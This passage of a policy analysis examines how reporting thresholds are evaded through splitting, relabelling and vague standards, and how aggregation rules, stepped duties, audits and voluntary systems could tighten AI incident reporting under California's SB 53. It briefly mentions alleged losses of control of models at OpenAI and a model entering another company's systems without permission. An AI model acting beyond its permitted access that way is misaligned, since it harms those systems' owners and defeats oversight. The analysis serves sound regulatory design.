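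The merger notification rules under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act add together assets that a buyer acquires from the same seller within 180 days. A buyer could wait until day 181 to avoid this, so another rule disregards any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply". The agencies then apply the Act to the substance of the deal.

Canon bought Toshiba's medical equipment business in 2016 in two steps. First, an interim buyer paid €800 for 95% of the shares, while Canon paid €5.28 billion for the other 5% and for options on the rest. Toshiba received its money at once, and Canon sought approval from antitrust authorities before taking the second step of using the options. The US Justice Department alleged that the companies had designed the structure to avoid the notice requirement, and in 2019 they agreed to pay $5 million. The European Commission fined Canon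 €28 million the same year because it considered the two steps a single merger that Canon had begun without permission. The Commission relied mainly on how the steps fitted together, so it had less need to prove what Canon had wanted to avoid.

The EU's highest court went further in *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, decided in 1999). An EU directive required an assessment of projects likely to have significant environmental effects. Ireland had exempted some kinds of project below a set size, including peat extraction under 50 hectares and new forests under 70 hectares. Several developers could each plant just under 70 hectares side by side without anyone assessing the combined effect. The court held that the directive's purpose "cannot be circumvented by the splitting of projects" and that Ireland had broken EU law by ignoring cumulative effects.

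The court didn't need to find that any developer had split a project on purpose. It held the state responsible for a threshold that let related projects escape together, so the remedy was to change the rule, not to punish the developers. Although people often cite the case against deliberate splitting, its reasoning is closer to an aggregation rule based on effects. That reasoning would also cover harm from several AI developers whose models share a weakness, when each company stays below the threshold without knowing about the others.

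### The case for purpose clauses and the case against

The tax scholar David Weisbach defended purpose clauses in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). A simple rule gives the right answer in common cases and the wrong one in some rare ones, but taxpayers look for the rare cases and make them common. A legislature that relies only on rules must then add a new one for each trick, which makes the law longer for everyone who has to read it. With an anti-abuse clause, it can leave the simple rule alone. Under the merger rules, for example, the agencies can keep an easily checked 180-day period without writing another rule for deals on day 181.

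Weisbach also argued in *Ten Truths About Tax Shelters* (2002) that tax planning generally produces nothing of value for society, so little is lost if an unclear clause deters someone from a borderline scheme.

Critics reply that people are entitled to know the law before they act. Joseph Isenbergh, another tax scholar, argued in 1982 that many categories in tax law are legal forms, so a judge who looks for the "substance" beneath them may find only a personal view of what the tax should be. Holmes said that a person may go as close to the line as he can, but this makes little sense if a court can later move the line. Graham Aaronson, a barrister who studied the question for the British government in 2011, advised against a broad anti-avoidance rule because it could undermine sensible tax planning. He recommended a narrow rule with safeguards, and the UK modeled its own rule on that proposal.

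Proving purpose also takes a lot of work, and most actions have more than one purpose. A company can put three products in three subsidiaries for reasons of tax, liability and history, and may also welcome the lower chance of a report. The clause must therefore specify whether avoidance has to be the only purpose, the main one or one of several. A looser test puts more innocent people at risk. The IRS seizures show the danger of letting officials infer purpose from a pattern and ask for an explanation afterwards.

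The earlier model of when splitting is worthwhile shows what the need for proof does to deterrence. Suppose a report would cost a developer C = $10 million in lawsuits and new restrictions, and that leaving injuries in separate files costs it nothing. The regulator has a probability p = 0.1 of noticing. Under an aggregation rule, the penalty F has to be at least C/p, or $100 million, to make reporting the cheaper choice. Under a purpose clause the regulator must also prove why the developer kept the files apart. If it succeeds with probability q = 0.3, the penalty has to be at least

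F = C / (pq) = $10 million / 0.03 ≈ $333 million.

These inputs are invented, but California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low under either rule even if p were five times higher. An aggregation rule also has an advantage not included in the formula, because it requires even an honest developer to count the 60 injuries together. A purpose clause applies only to a developer that meant to avoid reporting.

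### AI developers and purpose

Uncertainty about whether events should be counted together is a weaker objection to these rules for AI incidents than for taxes. A taxpayer who guesses wrongly may owe a large sum, while a developer that can't tell whether it has one incident or three can send California a short, confidential report. SB 53 also penalises only large developers, which can pay for legal advice more easily than a restaurant owner depositing cash. This argument would be weaker if the state could shut down models, because an unnecessary report would then be riskier for the developer.

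Weisbach's point about worthless planning applies only in part. Choosing how to count injuries in order to avoid a report benefits only the developer. But opening separate files for separate products can be good engineering, since each product may need its own repair and its own warning to customers. A clause that made engineers afraid to divide their work would do harm, so the clause should apply to the company's decision not to report rather than to how it organizes its files.

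The most serious difficulty is proving purpose. A bank customer has to act to split a deposit, and Canon had to find an interim buyer, but the developer only has to leave the 60 injuries separate. A clause aimed at a "device" might not cover that. Such a clause would work better against choices that leave a trace, such as limiting an investigation to June and July, calling a widely used product a trial, or arranging for two companies to share a training run. Internal messages can prove purpose, as they helped to do at Uber, but a regulator usually sees them only after it becomes suspicious.

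A regulator that needs a warning quickly can't wait for evidence of purpose. Gomez and colleagues point out that the International Health Regulations require notice of an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Evidence of purpose is more useful later, when the regulator decides on the penalty.

The risk to innocent people is real but manageable, because the worst features of the IRS cases came from the procedure, and a civil penalty imposed only after a hearing would avoid them. Lawmakers could also follow US tax law, which sets a lower penalty for taxpayers who disclose. A developer would tell the regulator that it was counting the dosing injuries as three incidents and explain why. If the regulator disagreed, the developer would have to file the report but would pay a smaller penalty than a company that had not disclosed.

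### States and purpose

Some of these objections are stronger when the rule applies to states, and others are weaker. A purpose clause in the Vienna Document would have achieved little, because the orders that might show why Russia divided its exercises are secret and no court could demand them. Each side already accuses the other of hiding one operation inside several exercises, and a purpose test would give both a new basis for that accusation. An innocent state risks less than an innocent shopkeeper, since a government wrongly made to combine two exercises only has to give extra notice and perhaps admit some observers.

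An aggregation rule based on visible facts would suit states better. It might combine all exercises by one country that overlap in time and fall within a set distance of each other, regardless of who commands them. Such a rule would have applied to much of what Russia did around Zapad-2017 without anyone having to see an order. As Giles warned, it would also combine some unrelated NATO exercises, and the alliance would have to accept the extra notices.

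A state could still get around this rule by holding its exercises weeks apart. But an army rehearsing a large operation needs its units to move at the same time, so spacing the exercises out would defeat part of their purpose. In the model, the rule raises k, which is what a government loses with each extra piece, whether or not another country accuses it of anything.

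## Softer lines, second triggers and the cost of too many reports

Aggregation rules and purpose clauses keep the threshold where it is and are meant to stop people from splitting events to stay below it. Lawmakers can also change the trigger itself, so that people gain less by staying under any one number. Most such changes increase the number of reports that someone has to read.

### Duties that grow in steps

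Under the imaginary law in the dosing example, a developer files nothing at 50 injuries and a full report at 51. Suppose again that the report costs it $10 million in lawsuits and new restrictions. A stepped law might require a short notice after the first injury, a fuller account after the tenth and the full report after the fiftieth. If these steps cost the developer $1 million, $3 million and $6 million, keeping the count at 50 saves it $6 million instead of $10 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty needed to make filing the full report cheaper than evading it falls from $100 million to $60 million.

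The first step does most to prevent splitting. A developer that treated 60 wrong doses as 60 incidents would escape a law whose first step came at ten injuries. If the first step came at one injury, the developer would have to file 60 short notices, and a regulator who received them would probably connect them because they concerned the same model. But steps help little if the consequences of reporting don't also increase with each step. If the first notice is enough to set off lawsuits, the developer has almost as much reason to avoid it as the full report.

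The closest theoretical support comes from Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). They study a decision-maker who relies on a measure that people can game, such as a bank that uses credit scores. They show that if the decision-maker can commit to a rule in advance, the rule should respond less sharply to the measure than the data seem to justify.

Suppose a regulator oversees four companies. Two have a true harm score of 9 and two have a score of 11, and the regulator wants to give each company as many days of inspection as its score. One company in each pair reports honestly, while the other understates its score, and does so more when more depends on the report. The regulator uses the rule

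days = 10 + w × (report − average report),

where w is the weight it gives to the reports. The two dishonest companies each understate their score by 2w.

| Weight w | Honest, true score 9 | Dishonest, true score 9 | Honest, true score 11 | Dishonest, true score 11 | Average squared error in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | 9 | 7.6 | 11 | 9.6 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | 9 | 7.8 | 11 | 9.8 | 0.29 |
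| 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 1.00 |

The middle columns show what each company reports. At a weight of 1, an honest company with a score of 9 and a dishonest one with a score of 11 both report 9, so the regulator can't tell them apart. At a weight of 0, every company reports its true score, but the regulator doesn't use the reports.

A regulator who kept recalculating the best weight from the latest reports, while companies kept adjusting, would end up at 0.68. The best weight to commit to is lower, 0.59. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 makes the dishonest reports more accurate and does almost no harm, because 0.68 was already the best weight for the existing reports. But 0.59 is hard to keep to, because once the more honest reports arrive, the regulator would do better to raise the weight to 0.74, and companies that expect this will understate more. A statute can help because officials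 can't change it after reading the reports.

Frankel and Kartik consider only straight-line rules, so they don't prove that several steps work better than one threshold. But a threshold concentrates a sharp response at one point, and their reasoning suggests spreading it out. Their result also depends on companies differing in how much they game the measure. If all four companies understated by the same amount, the regulator could add that amount back. Frankel and Kartik also assume that gaming does nobody any good. Where people stay under a threshold by preventing injuries, a gentler rule would weaken their incentive to do so.

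### Several measures, and triggers without a number

A law can also list several measures and require a report when any one of them passes its limit. If the law also limited how long a fault could last before it had to be reported, a developer that removed ten patients from the count to bring it down to 50 would still have to report a fault that lasted longer. SB 53's catastrophic category has two alternative measures, casualties and property damage, but both limits are very high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet falls below both.

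Extra measures work better against relabelling than against splitting. Splitting the dosing fault into monthly incidents reduces the number of people affected, the duration and the cost of each one, so the law would still need an aggregation rule. Extra measures also cause more harmless events to be reported. If a harmless event has an independent 5% chance of passing each of four limits, it has a 19% chance of passing at least one. Requiring an event to pass two limits, as DORA does for some incidents, cuts this to 1.4%, but then a company can exceed one limit without having to report.

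Some events may deserve a report whatever their size. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza that spreads between people. A government can't avoid this rule by splitting cases into smaller groups, because it would still have to report every group.

Gomez and colleagues would use such triggers for AI when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. The theft of a dangerous model's weights could meet all three conditions.

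People then argue over the definition. A laboratory can usually settle whether a patient has smallpox, but no comparable test exists for whether a developer has lost control of a model. The 80 or more losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI could have produced 80 reports or only a few, depending on how a law defined "loss of control". A company can also avoid finding out by not looking, as a government can by not testing patients. Triggers are most likely to work when they describe something outsiders can check, such as a model entering another company's systems without permission.

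### Keeping the number secret

People can't aim just below a threshold they don't know. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) used the example of speeding drivers to work out when secrecy helps. In an earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), he recommends announcing where the police are when there are few of them, and keeping it secret when there are many or when fines are high.

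Suppose a road has ten stretches, speeding on each is worth $20 to a driver, and the fine is $100. If the police secretly watch one stretch, the expected fine is $10 per stretch and drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce which stretch they are watching, drivers slow down only there. If the police have enough officers to secretly watch three stretches, the expected fine is $30 per stretch and drivers obey the limit on all ten.

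A secret threshold could work for cash deposits. If the Treasury drew a new number between $5,000 and $15,000 each day, John's deposits of $7,500 would exceed it on about a quarter of days, even if the bank failed to connect them. The bank files the report, so it could know the number while John, who is trying to avoid the report, did not. But an AI developer reports on itself, and it can't obey a duty that begins at a number it doesn't know. Companies could also soon work out a fixed secret number if they learned after each incident whether they had crossed it. By halving the range each time, a company could find a number between 1 and 64 in six incidents.

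A regulator can more easily keep secret which companies it will check. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) showed that short, random periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy, and found support for this in Belgian traffic data. An AI office with few auditors could choose one developer and one month at random, then examine every incident from that month that the developer had judged too small to report. But California's maximum penalty of $1 million is low, so a small secret risk of an audit might deter nobody. By Lazear's reasoning, the office might then do better to announce which records it will examine.

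Secrecy can also discourage behaviour that a regulator wants. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) presents a model in which a decision-maker gains by publishing its algorithm, even if people game it just as much, because publication pushes them to compete more on the features that cause good results.

### Watching the rate of harm

Some harm can't be counted as separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for continuing, mostly minor harm to a large population that has no clear beginning or end, as may be happening to some chatbot users. If the presence of such harm were enough to require a report, the duty to report would apply permanently and the regulator would learn nothing from a new report.

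They propose reporting unusual changes instead, as financial firms do when fraud losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Developers would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure each one continuously and report when its rate jumped, kept rising or passed a set limit.

The first step, a common measure, is still missing. OpenAI has published the share of its users who show signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential" and found a severe form in fewer than one in 1,000, though the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. These measures overlap but aren't the same, so nobody can compare the companies or add up their figures.

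A developer could also evade a tolerance. Suppose it must report when the rate rises more than 10% above a baseline, and it updates the baseline every quarter. If the rate grows 5% a quarter, it rises by 80% in three years without the developer ever having to report. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but it would still allow whatever harm existed at the start, so the law would also need a ceiling on the rate itself.

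A falling rate can also hide growing harm. OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 people was 0.07% of its weekly users. If the number of users rose by half and the rate fell to 0.06%, the total would rise to 720,000. A regulator would need both the rate and the total, and would need to know whether the developer had changed the software that flags these conversations.

### Evidence from someone other than the reporter

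All these triggers still depend on what the reporting company records and chooses to send. Information from other sources raises p, the chance of detection, without changing the threshold.

Audits are one such source. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. The inspected banks filed more reports, particularly when the authorities followed up by intervening. The increase included higher-quality reports, so the banks were not simply filing everything to protect themselves.

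Audits depend on logs, which the EU's AI Act requires to be kept for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that this may be too short to trace an attack that builds up slowly. In the dosing example, if the developer kept logs for only six months, those from early March would be gone by 10 September, when its staff connected the three products.

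Members of the public and workers can report too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a study of collisions between wildlife and aircraft in the United States. The aviation regulator's systems captured an estimated 91% of collisions. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%.

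However, people often don't think of telling the government. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. California's public portal may therefore miss most of what users notice. Requiring hospitals and app companies to pass complaints to the model's developer would collect more, but the developer would then have to pass them on to the government. If it doesn't, whistleblowers can help, but the law has to protect them well enough to make the risk worth taking.

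### Whether a standard is harder to evade

A standard gives companies no number to stay under. The SEC's cyber rule requires a listed company to disclose an incident if it is material, meaning that there is a "substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important", according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Finalizes Cyber Rules for Public Companies*. The company must disclose the incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, with a narrow exception for national security and public safety, according to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023).

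A company can't escape this rule by splitting its losses into amounts of $999,999. It can still decide that an incident is not material, or put off that decision as long as the delay is not unreasonable. It may also know little about a breach at a supplier. Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* notes that a company need not make inquiries outside its regular channels of communication with the supplier.

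Four settlements from October 2024 show how companies can play down a breach even when there is no numeric threshold to evade. All four companies were victims of the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers spread malicious code through widely used network management software. According to Dissent (2024), in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya paid $1 million, and Check Point and Mimecast paid just under $1 million each.

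Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* describes two methods. Check Point and Unisys knew that hackers had breached their systems but kept describing such attacks in general or hypothetical terms. Avaya and Mimecast disclosed their breaches but left out details the SEC thought investors would want.

The SEC charged the companies with negligence, so these cases don't prove that anyone set out to deceive investors. Even the SEC's commissioners disagreed about what the standard required. Two dissented, and Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure* reports their objection that the agency was making rules through enforcement and relying on immaterial details. The orders also don't test the 2023 rule, because the companies' conduct came before it took effect, as Husch Blackwell's *SEC Charges Public Companies with Misleading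 Cyber Disclosures* (2024) explains.

Five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind the rule's requirement to disclose incidents. They wrote again in April 2026, in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). A summary by Free Writings says they wanted the SEC to rescind or significantly narrow the rule's disclosure requirements. They were still campaigning in June, according to *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026). As of early December 2026, there was no known SEC proposal to repeal the rule, so it remained in force.

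Investor materiality would also be a poor trigger for AI incidents. A loss of $100 million is 0.01% of the value of a $1 trillion company, so shareholders might not care about it, and the people hurt may not be shareholders. A safety law would need to require reports based on whether an incident matters to the public, though the developer would still be the first to judge that.

Wei and Heim found that vague triggers help companies avoid their duties. When US rules left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that a defect existed or that it affected safety. In one case, the carmaker later recalled vehicles for the problem it had denied.

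They also cite a study of state data breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Companies took advantage of a vague standard in one case and a precise exemption in the other. A law can combine the two approaches by listing events that always need a report and adding a general duty to report serious events that the list misses. Each would then be harder to exploit.

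### When more reports carry less information

A regulator worried about missing incidents can lower the threshold, add triggers or raise the penalty for failing to report. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, shows how these remedies can go too far. In his model, the government uses banks' reports of suspicious transactions to choose whom to investigate, and fines a bank that doesn't report money laundering. When the fine is too high, banks also report transactions that are hardly suspicious, and the government finds it harder to tell which reports matter.

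Suppose an office can investigate 20 reports a month. If it receives 40 and ten of them describe real crimes, choosing at random will uncover five on average. If a higher fine brings in 400 reports, of which 12 describe real crimes, choosing at random will uncover fewer than one on average. The office finds far fewer crimes even though it receives two more useful reports. Good sorting would reduce this loss, but banks that report everything give the office less help with the sorting.

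FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, or more than 12,000 a day. As with currency reports, the volume alone doesn't prove that most of them are useless, and the Italian inspections suggest that more pressure can produce useful reports. But in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) modelled rules that let banks report according to risk, and found that more accurate reporting can come with weaker deterrence.

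Takáts's remedies would suit AI incident reporting less well than bank reporting. The summary of the working-paper version of *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. A bank loses little by reporting a customer, so a fee could discourage it from reporting too readily. A developer reports on itself and already expects reporting to harm it, so a fee would give it another reason not to report. Developers are less likely than banks to send too many reports, unless the law requires them to report very common events.

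Near misses probably far outnumber harmful incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that they may happen up to 300 times as often. If the same were true of AI, ten harmful incidents a year could come with as many as 3,000 near misses. An office with five analysts, each working 200 days a year and spending two days on a report, could read only 500 reports a year. The analysts would have to rely on short forms and automatic sorting, and might miss the few warnings that mattered.

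A large collection of incident reports also creates security risks. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers could target the reporting system. California has not yet decided how to handle incoming reports, and in their Carnegie report, Ziosi and others list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks.

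### Mandatory reports and voluntary ones

One way to limit the number of reports is to require them only for severe events and make the rest voluntary. Wei and Heim examined nine safety-critical US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. In these industries, reporting is generally mandatory for events that have caused serious harm and tends to be voluntary for near misses.

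Mandatory reporting can change companies' behaviour as well as inform the regulator. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because companies took more care. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a short first report soon after discovery, with details to follow, as SB 53 already allows.

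The model for voluntary reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1975. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim explain that systems for learning usually need to be separate from systems for punishing, since people won't volunteer information that may get them fined.

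The same design failed on the railways, where NASA also runs a confidential system for reporting near misses. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join. The developers compete fiercely and already keep much about their models secret. Their staff also have almost no unions, whereas in aviation unions help to run another voluntary programme.

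A voluntary channel could therefore add to mandatory reporting for AI but couldn't replace it. Lawmakers would also have to decide what protection a voluntary report gives. If it gave complete immunity, a developer could escape the penalty for a serious incident by filing it as a near miss. To prevent this, the law could withhold immunity for any incident the developer already had a duty to report.
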